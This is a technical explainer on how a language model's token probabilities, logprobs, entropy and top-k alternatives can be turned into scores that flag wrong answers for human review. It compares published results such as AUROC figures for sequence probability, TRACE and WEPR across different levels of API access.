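# Using a language model's own confidence to detect its errors, and what each kind of access allows

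## Token probabilities, errors and levels of access

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model writes an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

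These probabilities can also help find mistakes. A model that spreads its probability over many tokens, or writes a token to which it gave a low probability, may be giving a wrong answer, and software can flag that answer for a person to check. This takes little extra computation, because the model has to compute the probabilities anyway. The main practical obstacle is getting access to them. Some companies that offer a model through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) return only text, while others also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can read the probabilities of all tokens.

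### From a prompt to one written token

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The network's layers then compute a hidden state, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each position in the text. The model uses only the hidden state at the last position to choose the next token. It multiplies this state by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives each entry a raw score called a logit.

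Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $K$ is the vocabulary size and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the probabilities favour the tokens with the highest logits. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of three words that might follow "The dog chased". The logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The probability of "cat" rises to 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 (the paper rounds this up to 0.90) and falls to 0.50 at a temperature of 2.

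Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but never their order. An error score that uses the scaled probabilities will therefore change with the temperature, even for the same question and model. The overall level of the logits can't be recovered from the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

The last step is decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "car" would be chosen about one time in ten, and a low-probability token can be written purely by chance. The chosen token is added to the text and the whole calculation starts again. Hydari and Iqbal add that the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities from one run to the next, because servers process requests in changing batches, which causes small numerical differences.

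The model never computes a probability for every possible answer. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of 20 tokens. An error score for a whole answer therefore has to start from probabilities for single tokens.

Once the decoder has picked a token, the rest of the distribution is no longer needed to write the answer, and serving software normally discards it. The full distribution also takes up a lot of space. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), a study of how to train small models on the stored outputs of large ones, reports sizes for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. All the logits for one position take up 303,872 bytes, while the 256 most likely tokens take up 1,536. The full logits for a 500-token answer would therefore take up about 152 megabytes, compared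 with a few kilobytes for the text. Size explains why no provider sends the whole distribution, but not why some send none of it.

### Logprobs and token entropy

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a probability, the logprob:

$$\ell_i = \ln p_i$$

A logprob of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. In the toy example, "cat" has a logprob of −0.42 and "car" one of about −2.3. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. That product soon becomes too small to compute with reliably, so it is more convenient to add the logprobs.

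A logprob describes one token. Token entropy describes the whole distribution at one position:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when a single token has all the probability and highest, at $\ln K$, when all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.9. The three-word example has an entropy of 0.45 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.85 at 1, and 1.03 at 2.

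The written token can have the same logprob in two distributions with different entropies. Suppose a model gives the written token a probability of 0.5. If the other 0.5 goes to a single alternative, the entropy is 0.69. If it is spread evenly over fifty alternatives, the entropy is 2.65. The written token's logprob is −0.69 in both cases, so someone who sees only that logprob cannot tell them apart.

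### Ranking wrong answers above right ones

A detector receives a question and one answer to it. It has no answer key, and it returns a number that should be higher when the answer is wrong. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, define the ideal. If $I$ stands for everything the detector can observe, and an answer is either right or wrong, the best possible score is

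$$u^{*}(I) = P(\text{wrong} \mid I)$$

Access to the model determines what $I$ contains. How close a real detector comes to the ideal depends on how well it uses $I$.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading. Take one wrong answer and one right answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the wrong one has the higher risk score, with ties counting as half:

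$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is a different property. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, define it for a confidence score $C$, where high means probably right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid C = q) = q$$

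Of the answers that receive a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right.

A confidence score can rank answers correctly without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Imagine ten answers, five right and five wrong, and a detector that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. All 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 1, and a user who rejects everything below 0.97 will catch every error. But the scores are poorly calibrated, because the answers given a 95% chance of being right are all wrong. A detector that gives all ten answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on this set but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

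Bad calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A developer with enough labelled answers can map each score to the frequency of correct answers observed at that score, but no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can improve their ranking. That is a good reason to judge detectors first by AUROC, which measures ranking. However, AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while a user has to choose one. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, therefore also cap the share of correct answers that a detector may flag by mistake, at levels from 1% to 15%, and count the wrong answers it catches within each cap. For a team with few reviewers, this count is more useful than AUROC.

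### What counts as an error

Some wrong answers are false statements about the world. Others are failures of reasoning, such as a wrong result in arithmetic or a program that does not do what the user asked. A third kind goes beyond its source, as when a summary contains a claim that the original article does not support. Such a claim is an error even if it is true, because the task was to stay within the article.

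*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors over 17 datasets, covers all of these, along with calls to software tools and questions in several languages. It gives each answer a single label, because smaller units such as sentences or claims are hard to define in the same way for a summary and for a program. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, so any mistakes it made affect the benchmark's AUROC figures. The benchmark leaves out answers in which the answering model declined to respond.

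Most of this literature uses the word "hallucination" for every kind of error. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, object that this groups together failures with different causes. They single out confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, on one run and "KRAS G12D" on the next. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data instead gives the same wrong answer every time. The distinction matters for any method that relies on probabilities, because a model that answers arbitrarily should divide its probability among several answers, while one that has learned a falsehood need not.

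### Three levels of access

With text-only access, the user receives only the written answer. Probability access adds the logprobs of the written tokens and perhaps the top-k logprobs, those of the k most likely tokens at each position. Full access includes all of this and lets the user run the weights and read every logit, hidden state and other internal activation. Probability access varies a lot in practice. When Pawar and colleagues requested five candidates per token, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned one.

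Researchers often call the three levels black-box, grey-box and white-box. Li and colleagues use the terms this way, as do *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) and *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), but many others use them differently. Moslonka and Garnier (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, apply "black-box" to APIs that return a few top logprobs per token, and Pawar and colleagues do much the same. *HALT* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a detector that reads the top 20 logprobs. Wang and Zhang count token probabilities as white-box information, as do Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *The Origins of Stochasticity*.

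So the same logprob can fall under any of the three labels. A developer whose provider returns only text could read that a "black-box" detector works well, adopt it, and then discover that it needs logprobs the provider does not supply. The terms "text-only", "probability" and "full" access make that mistake less likely.

More access does not guarantee better detection. On Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, Li and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.661 for text-only detectors, 0.665 for those that use probabilities and 0.659 for those that read internal activations. Individual detectors varied widely, though. One activation-based detector scored 0.755 and another scored 0.567.

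### What a check costs

The kind of check that takes the least compute uses the logprobs returned with the answer, since the detector only has to do some arithmetic on them. The next kind runs a different model once over the finished text. This second model can be small, and because the text is complete, it can process all the tokens together instead of writing them one by one. The third kind generates further text with the same model and usually takes the most compute. Zhu and colleagues note that the compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so ten more answers take about ten times as much as the first.

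The detectors discussed here belong to the first two kinds. They make no extra calls of any kind to the model being checked. They can use a confidence figure that the model includes in its original answer, but they cannot request one afterward.

The rule excludes some of the best-known methods in the field, which either sample the model repeatedly or ask it to check itself:

- Semantic entropy samples several answers, typically ten, groups those that mean the same thing (so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one) and computes the entropy over the groups.
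- Self-consistency samples several answers and takes the degree of agreement among them as the confidence.
- P(True), which comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), shows the model its own proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the reply "True".

Ou and colleagues class P(True) as needing little compute because it takes only one call. It is still not allowed here, because that call goes to the model being checked.

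It is unclear how much the rule reduces accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of tasks and models, well above the 0.698 they found for P(True). When Li and colleagues tested question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy reached only 0.625, while perplexity, which is computed from the logprobs of a single answer, reached 0.760. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question and Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, which may explain part of the difference between their semantic entropy scores. In tests by Ou and colleagues, two methods that compare sampled answers pair by pair performed best overall, followed by the plain probability of the written answer. They tested only models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, so these rankings may not hold for large models.

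Zhu and colleagues point out another drawback of repeated sampling. It scores a set of answers, so the user cannot tell from the score whether a particular answer is reliable.

The rule limits users with text-only access the most. Li and colleagues tested four text-only detectors. Three of them need five additional answers to each question, and they scored between 0.68 and 0.69 on Llama 3.2 3B. The fourth needs no additional answers and uses the confidence that the model states in words, but it scored only 0.58 on the same model.

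## Scores from the probabilities of the written tokens

The most limited form of probability access gives a user one logprob for each token in the answer and nothing about the tokens the model could have written instead. A detector has to turn these logprobs into a single risk score. It can add them up, average them or take the lowest, and these methods can rank the same answers quite differently.

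### Four common scores

Let $p_t$ be the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position $t$, let $\ell_t = \ln p_t$ be that token's logprob, and let $T$ be the number of tokens in the answer. Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities:

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\Big)$$

The mean logprob divides the sum of the logprobs by the number of tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of its negative:

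$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t \qquad\qquad \text{PPL} = \exp(-\bar{\ell})$$

The minimum token probability is the probability of the least likely token in the answer:

$$p_{\min} = \min_t \, p_t$$

High perplexity indicates a high risk of error, as does a low value of any of the other three. Perplexity and mean logprob always rank answers in the same order of risk, so they have the same AUROC. Papers use the names loosely. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) defines perplexity as above, while *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) uses the word for the average negative logprob, without the exponential. Both definitions give the same ranking, but a threshold chosen for one will not work for the other.

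Suppose a model writes a four-token answer and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.52 and 0.99. The third token's probability is close to one half. The table compares this answer with three others.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Mean logprob | Perplexity | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens: 0.98, 0.95, 0.52, 0.99 | 0.48 | −0.18 | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| Four tokens, each 0.832 | 0.48 | −0.18 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
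| The first answer plus 16 tokens, each 0.99 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| 100 tokens, each 0.99 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Only the minimum differs between the first two rows, because the other scores can be the same for one very doubtful token as for four slightly doubtful ones. In the third row, the same very doubtful token appears in a longer sentence, and perplexity falls almost to 1, its lowest possible value, because the average now includes 16 easy tokens. The last row shows the opposite problem, where the answer's length gives it the lowest sequence probability of the four even though the model was nearly certain of every token.

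The minimum avoids both problems in these examples, but it depends on only one token. A longer answer is also more likely to contain a low value for a harmless reason, such as an unusual adjective.

### What answer length does to a score

The usual objection to sequence probability, given in *ChemAU* (2025), a study of chemistry questions, is that it falls as an answer gets longer, even when the meaning stays the same. The usual remedy is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens, which gives the mean logprob. According to *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), this can overcorrect and make short answers look too risky.

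In several tests, dividing by length made detection worse. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia questions, elementary maths problems and Google search questions. They asked for each answer once as a short phrase and once as a full sentence, and had another language model grade the answers. On short phrases, sequence probability had an average AUROC of 0.720 across the six models, compared with 0.713 for its length-normalised version. On full sentences the gap was larger, at 0.617 compared with 0.547. Their explanation, illustrated by the third row of the table, is that most tokens are easy to predict, and averaging over them dilutes the few that indicate uncertainty.

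The length of an answer can also be evidence of error. *TokUR* (2025) tested scores on worked solutions to maths problems from three datasets. A detector that used only length, treating longer solutions as riskier, was competitive with uncertainty scores. Dividing the log-likelihood by length lowered its AUROC on these problems. One plausible reason is that a model writes more when a problem is hard for it, so penalising length helps a score detect errors.

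That gain disappears when the answers are all about equally long. In *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems in which several language models work together, length alone had an AUROC of 0.663 averaged over 20 settings, but only 0.560 when answers of similar length were compared.

Some of the apparent benefit of sequence probability comes from how researchers grade answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic ways of deciding whether an answer is correct. Several common ones count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and these tend to mark long answers wrong. Sequence probability also marks long answers as risky, so the two errors coincide and it looks better than it is. The paper also proves that random grading errors do not favour any detector, whereas errors that correlate with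 a detector's score distort the ranking.

Of the grading methods tested, language models used as graders agreed best with human judgements of 450 answers. Detectors that used only the answer's length were competitive when answers were graded by word overlap, but ranked last when language models did the grading.

The results from Aichberger and colleagues fit this account. When they graded the short phrases by word overlap, sequence probability had an average AUROC of 0.826, about 0.1 higher than when a language model graded them. Its lead over the best method that samples ten answers was also larger, at 0.019 instead of 0.011. Published AUROCs for sequence probability are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what graded the answers.

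For very long outputs, the product of the token probabilities becomes so small that normalisation may be necessary. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers, and its long-answer test used responses averaging 1,740 tokens. This advice is for a method that combines several sampled answers, so it may not apply to scoring a single answer. It also does not contradict Aichberger and colleagues, because their longest answers were single sentences. A developer with labelled answers can compare both versions, ideally within groups of similar length as well as overall.

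### The probability of a wording is not the probability of a claim

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives a probability of 0.40 to the answer "Canberra", 0.30 to "It's Canberra" and 0.25 to "The capital is Canberra". All three make the same claim, so the model's confidence in that claim is 0.95, but whichever version it writes will have a sequence probability of 0.40 or less. On another question, the same model might give 0.60 to one short name and 0.40 to a different name. Sequence probability ranks the 0.60 answer as more reliable than any of the Canberra answers, although the model's confidence in it is only 0.60.

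In general, the probability of a claim $c$ is the sum over all the wordings $y$ that express it:

$$P(c) = \sum_{y \text{ expresses } c} P(y)$$

The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it, and a single written answer gives only one of those probabilities. Aichberger and colleagues consider a score based on the most probable meaning instead of the most probable wording, and note that estimating it takes several outputs. Methods such as semantic entropy sample several answers for the same reason.

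The problem also affects individual tokens. If the model starts with "The", that token may have a low probability only because "Canberra" and "It's" were equally good openings. The minimum token probability would then come from a word that has nothing to do with the fact. Later in the sentence, "capital" and "is" are almost forced, so their high probabilities don't indicate whether Canberra is the right city. A logprob alone doesn't distinguish doubt about a fact from a choice between equally good wordings. The most probable alternatives at the same position can help, because a reader or a program can check whether they would change the meaning.

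### Giving more weight to the tokens that carry the answer

A detector can reduce the influence of filler without calling the model again, by giving each token a weight $w_t$ according to its importance:

$$R_w = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = 1$$

With equal weights, the risk is the negative mean logprob, which is 0.18 in the four-token example. If the third token answers the question and gets a weight of 0.7, while the others get 0.1 each, the risk rises to 0.47.

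Methods differ in how they set the weights. TokenSAR (2024) removes one token at a time and uses a small language model to measure how much the meaning of the answer changes. MARS (2024) estimates how much each part of the answer contributes to its meaning. A third approach gives extra weight to names, which it finds with name-recognition software. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) describe the practical performance of such weighting schemes as only moderate in *Probabilities Are All You Need*.

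A cruder option is to score only the tokens that contain the answer. A developer can ask the model to put its final answer on a separate line and ignore the tokens elsewhere. This requires no weighting model, but the developer has to know where the answer is. The experiment by Aichberger and colleagues gives this approach some support. On the same questions, the AUROC of sequence probability was about 0.10 higher for short phrases, which contain little besides the answer, than for full sentences. The evidence is indirect, because the two sets of answers differed in wording and perhaps in accuracy.

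Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, scored each statement in a program, since statements are natural spans in code. Their system ran the partial program as the model wrote it. When a check failed and the error message did not locate the fault, the system went back to the statement with the highest risk score and had the model rewrite from there. Of eight scores tested with seven code models, the average negative logprob of a statement and its maximum token entropy did best overall. Most of the improvement came from the checks' feedback, and the risk scores added a smaller amount. The average negative logprob requires only the probabilities of the written tokens, but rewriting requires further generation.

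### TRACE and the position of doubt

A detector can keep the values in order and look for places where risk is concentrated, instead of deciding which words matter. *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) computes such a score from two values at each position, the surprisal of the written token, which is its negative logprob ($s_t = -\ell_t$), and the token entropy $H_t$. A user who receives only one logprob per token can compute the surprisal but not the entropy, which depends on the whole distribution.

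TRACE combines the values with fixed weights:

$$R_{\text{TRACE}} = 0.40\,D(H) + 0.40\,M(H) + 0.20\,\frac{\sum_t s_t}{T^{1/4}}$$

$D$ is an entropy score that gives more weight to early positions. $M$ is the highest entropy in any window of four tokens, so a short stretch of high entropy counts as much in a long answer as in a short one. The last term falls between a sum and an average. For a 16-token answer, it divides the total surprisal by 2, while an average would divide it by 16.

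To see whether the location of risk within an answer matters, Xu and colleagues sorted about 1,900 answers into three groups by average risk. They then split each group by how far the risk in an answer's riskiest stretch exceeded the answer's average. In the group with the lowest average risk, 22% of the answers without a marked spike were wrong, compared with 55% of those with one. The answers with spikes also had somewhat higher average risk, which may explain part of the difference. In the middle group, the averages were much closer, but the error rates were still 59% without a marked spike and 84% with one.

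The main comparison used answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, to questions in several languages (MLQA), arithmetic word problems (SVAMP), trivia (TriviaQA) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). TRACE+, a second version, learns from labelled answers how to combine features of the same sequence. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | MLQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
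|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
| Mean logprob | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.619 | 0.719 |
| Minimum probability | 0.741 | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.585 | 0.717 |
| TokenSAR | 0.659 | 0.841 | 0.793 | 0.661 | 0.739 |
| MARS | 0.726 | 0.843 | 0.802 | 0.645 | 0.754 |
| TRACE | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.835 | 0.641 | 0.772 |
| TRACE+ | 0.803 | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.792 |

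Relevance weighting helped on arithmetic, where correctness depends on one number. It did badly on MLQA, where the mean logprob was also weak, which suggests that much of the information about correctness there came from answer length. No score did well on TruthfulQA, which is to be expected if the model had learned some of the misconceptions and repeated them with confidence.

TRACE's advantage depends heavily on entropy. Its surprisal term alone averaged an AUROC of 0.758, the same as plain sequence probability. A version of TRACE+ restricted to surprisal features reached 0.770, so with only one logprob per written token, tracking position added about 0.01. Removing the surprisal features from the full TRACE+ left its AUROC unchanged at 0.792, while removing answer length cut it to 0.757. Xu and colleagues also found that TRACE+ led within each group of short, medium and long answers, so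 it does more than measure length.

Most of TRACE+'s lead in ranking answers also depends on labelled examples from the task at hand. When it was trained on three of the four tasks and tested on the remaining one, its AUROC was within 0.003 of the best competing score in three cases and 0.016 higher in the fourth, TruthfulQA.

### Where the simple scores hold their own

On short factual answers, it is hard to do much better than sequence probability. Aichberger and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.721 for it across all their settings, compared with 0.707 for the best of five methods that draw ten extra answers. Sequence probability scored highest in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer format and grading method. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, sequence probability, which needs no training, averaged 0.758. LARS, a scoring model trained on labelled answers, also averaged 0.758,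 and a probe that reads the model's internal activations averaged 0.766. When they repeated the comparison on seven other models, sequence probability had the highest average AUROC of any score outside the TRACE family on four, including Llama 3.1 70B.

How well the score detects errors depends on how the model chose its tokens. Aichberger and colleagues derive their score from the probability of the most likely answer, which greedy decoding approximates well. Sampling may produce a less likely answer, whose probability measures something different. On TriviaQA, greedy answers gave clearly higher AUROCs than sampled ones. Beam search, which follows several candidate answers at once to find a more probable one, improved little on greedy decoding.

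Results also vary a great deal between models, so a developer can't assume that a score that works on one will work on another. On TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues found that sequence probability beat semantic entropy by 0.847 to 0.753 with Qwen3-4B, but lost by 0.597 to 0.814 with Llama 3.2 3B, a model of similar size. Nguyen and colleagues compared sequence probability with semantic density, which measures how close in meaning an answer is to a set of sampled alternatives. Across five older models and two question sets, sequence probability won six of ten comparisons, but it lost badly on both sets with Llama 2 13B. They graded answers by word overlap, which may have favored sequence probability.

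These scores give mixed results on reasoning problems. Ou and colleagues asked four small models to answer school maths problems without any working. Sequence probability scored between 0.47 and 0.62, and perplexity between 0.39 and 0.61. These figures are imprecise because the models solved very few of the problems, but they give little reason to rely on either score. The SVAMP results above are much better. *TokUR* tested worked solutions and found that the summed log-likelihood did better than the average log-likelihood.

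These scores also work poorly on whole programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, AUROCs for the two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.2 1B were 0.48 to 0.59 for sequence probability and 0.52 to 0.64 for perplexity, with standard errors of around 0.05. One wrong symbol can make a program fail, and many of a program's tokens reflect free choices, such as variable names.

A single score works worst on long text. *IUQ* (2026) reports that scores based on token probabilities become less effective as the output grows. To address this, it asks about individual claims and scores the short answers, which requires extra model calls. If those calls aren't allowed, a detector can still split the finished text into sentences or claims and score each one from the logprobs it already has. A reviewer then at least knows which sentence to check, and a doubtful date in one sentence is no longer averaged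 with the rest of the page.

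## Scores from the leading alternatives, and how many are enough

An API that returns top-k logprobs shows part of how the model divided its probability among the tokens it didn't write, which the written token's logprob leaves out. Suppose a model writes a token with a probability of 0.52 at two positions in an answer, so the token's logprob is −0.65 at both. At the contested position, one alternative has a probability of 0.44 and four others have 0.01 each. At the scattered position, 48 alternatives have 0.01 each.

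The margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities, separates the two positions:

$$m = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

The margin is 0.08 at the contested position and 0.51 at the scattered one. Token entropy is 0.89 nats (units based on natural logarithms) at the contested position and 2.55 at the scattered one. A small margin and a high entropy both usually count as signs of risk, so the contested position is riskier by margin and the scattered one is riskier by entropy.

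Margin and entropy measure different kinds of doubt. The margin is small when the top two tokens have similar probabilities, for example when either of two dates could be right. Entropy also depends on how many tokens are plausible, for example when a question asks for the name of an obscure village and dozens of names would fit.

Neither measure is certain to improve on the logprob. If every candidate began a different answer and the probabilities were well calibrated, the written token would be right 52% of the time at both positions, and the alternatives would add nothing. They can help when either condition fails, because the 48 weak rivals might all be other ways to begin the same answer, or the model might be overconfident when it has many options. We need experiments to find out how often this happens.

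The alternatives also show the rank of the written token. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a written token with a probability of 0.1. Its logprob is the same whether it was the most likely token in a wide distribution or was sampled even though another token had most of the probability.

### Entropy from a truncated list

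The margin needs only two candidates, but exact entropy needs the whole vocabulary. A user who sees the top $k$ candidates can calculate the missing probability:

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

There are several ways to treat it. Moslonka and Garnier leave the visible probabilities as they are and add up their contributions:

$$H_k = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

*HALT* instead renormalises the visible probabilities, dividing each by $1-\varepsilon$ so that they add up to 1, and then computes the entropy. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (Kaltchenko, 2025) treats all the hidden tokens as one extra token with probability $\varepsilon$. The table applies these methods to the two positions.

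| Quantity | Contested position | Scattered position |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob of the written token | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Margin | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| True entropy | 0.89 | 2.55 |
| Top 20, left as they are | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| Top 20, renormalised | 0.89 | 1.37 |
| Top 20 plus one extra token | 0.89 | 1.57 |
| Top 5, left as they are | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Top 5, renormalised | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Top 5 plus one extra token | 0.89 | 0.89 |

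None of these methods can overstate the true entropy. With 20 candidates, all of them correctly rank the scattered position above the contested one. With five, leaving the values alone or renormalising them reverses the order, and Kaltchenko's method gives an exact tie because it treats 44 hidden tokens with a probability of 0.01 each as a single token with a probability of 0.44.

The missing probability would have given a warning, since it is 0.44 at the scattered position and only 0.01 at the contested one. Renormalising discards that number. *AdaKP* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses a standard identity to show how the pieces fit together:

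$$H = (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{H}_k + h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon H_{\text{tail}}$$

Here $\hat{H}_k$ is the renormalised entropy, $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ measures the uncertainty about whether the next token is visible or hidden, and $H_{\text{tail}}$ is the entropy among the hidden tokens. A user who sees the top $k$ can calculate everything except $H_{\text{tail}}$.

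### The most that truncation can hide

The unknown term has an upper limit. Suppose there are $N$ hidden tokens. Their combined contribution to the true entropy is

$$H - H_k = -\sum_{i>k} p_i \ln p_i = -\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon + \varepsilon H_{\text{tail}}$$

Entropy is highest when all the options are equally likely, so $H_{\text{tail}}$ is at most $\ln N$. This gives

$$H - H_k \le \varepsilon \ln\frac{N}{\varepsilon}$$

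The missing entropy is largest when the hidden tokens share the missing probability equally. At the scattered position, the top 20 candidates cover a probability of 0.71 and contribute 1.215 nats. The other 29 tokens share 0.29, so they contribute at most 0.29 × ln 100, or 1.335 nats. The upper bound on the total is therefore 2.55 nats, which equals the true entropy because the hidden tokens in this example are equally likely.

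In practice, the user would not know that only 29 hidden tokens have any probability. If $N$ is the rest of a 150,000-token vocabulary, the bound rises to 3.82 nats, and the true entropy could be as high as 5.03. Moslonka and Garnier get a tighter bound by having the model sample only from its 50 most likely tokens, which leaves $50-k$ hidden tokens it could have written.

The missing entropy also has a lower limit. No hidden token can be more likely than the last visible one, so each has a surprisal of at least $\ln(1/p_k)$, and

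$$H \ge H_k + \varepsilon\ln\frac{1}{p_k}$$

With five candidates, this gives 2.55 at the scattered position and 0.89 at the contested one, which restores the correct order. The values are exact only because every hidden token in the example has the same probability as the last visible one, but the inequality always holds. A developer whose API returns at most five candidates can add this term without extra data. The detectors described below do not use it, so its effect on error detection is unknown.

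### How much probability the top ten or twenty cover

Moslonka and Garnier measured the missing probability on 180,000 tokens written by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight model. At $k = 10$, the median was below 0.0001. Even if the model had spread that much probability evenly over its whole vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the missing entropy would be only about 0.002 nats, so for a typical token, ten candidates give almost the same entropy as the full distribution.

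A typical token is easy to predict, though, and a detector depends most on the unusual ones. *HALT* reports that, across 12 models, the top candidates covered 93% to 99% of the probability at $k = 10$ and 95% to 99.7% at $k = 20$. This is compatible with the tiny median, because a few very wide distributions can raise the average missing probability to several percent even when most positions are missing almost none. Top-k entropy is therefore least accurate where the model was least certain. This may do little harm to a ranking, since a wide distribution still looks wide when 20 candidates are visible.

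### What the alternatives add to a detector

The simplest detector based on top-k entropy averages it over the answer. Moslonka and Garnier call this the entropy production rate, or EPR:

$$\text{EPR}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_k(t)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The original formula uses base-2 logarithms, which changes the scale but not the ranking of answers. EPR needs no labelled examples, but like the mean logprob, it can dilute the effect of one doubtful token.

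A learned version, the weighted entropy production rate (WEPR), treats each rank separately. At each position, a candidate with probability $p$ contributes $-p\ln p$ to the entropy. For each rank, WEPR takes the average and the highest contribution across the answer. Logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, then learns a weight for each of these numbers, so 15 candidates per position give 30 weights and a constant. Including the highest contributions allows a single uncertain position to raise the score of a long answer.

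Moslonka and Garnier tested both scores on four open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using 15 candidates per token. They compared the scores with HalluDetect, another trained detector that reads token probabilities, and with SelfCheckGPT, which samples ten more answers and measures how well they agree with the original. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

| Method | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Web search questions (WebQuestions) | Missing source pages |
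|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| WEPR | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| HalluDetect | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

For the last column, the models answered 50 questions about an 81-page financial report, with and without the relevant pages, and the detectors had to identify the answers written without those pages. WEPR learned its weights only from trivia questions, so the result suggests that the weights also work on another kind of task, although one report is a narrow test. On the web search questions, WEPR's lead over the untrained EPR shrank from 0.07 to 0.04.

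The WEPR weights can also score individual tokens. In a separate check, human annotators judged 78% of these scores acceptable. False alarms often came from choices of style or sentence structure, especially near the start of an answer.

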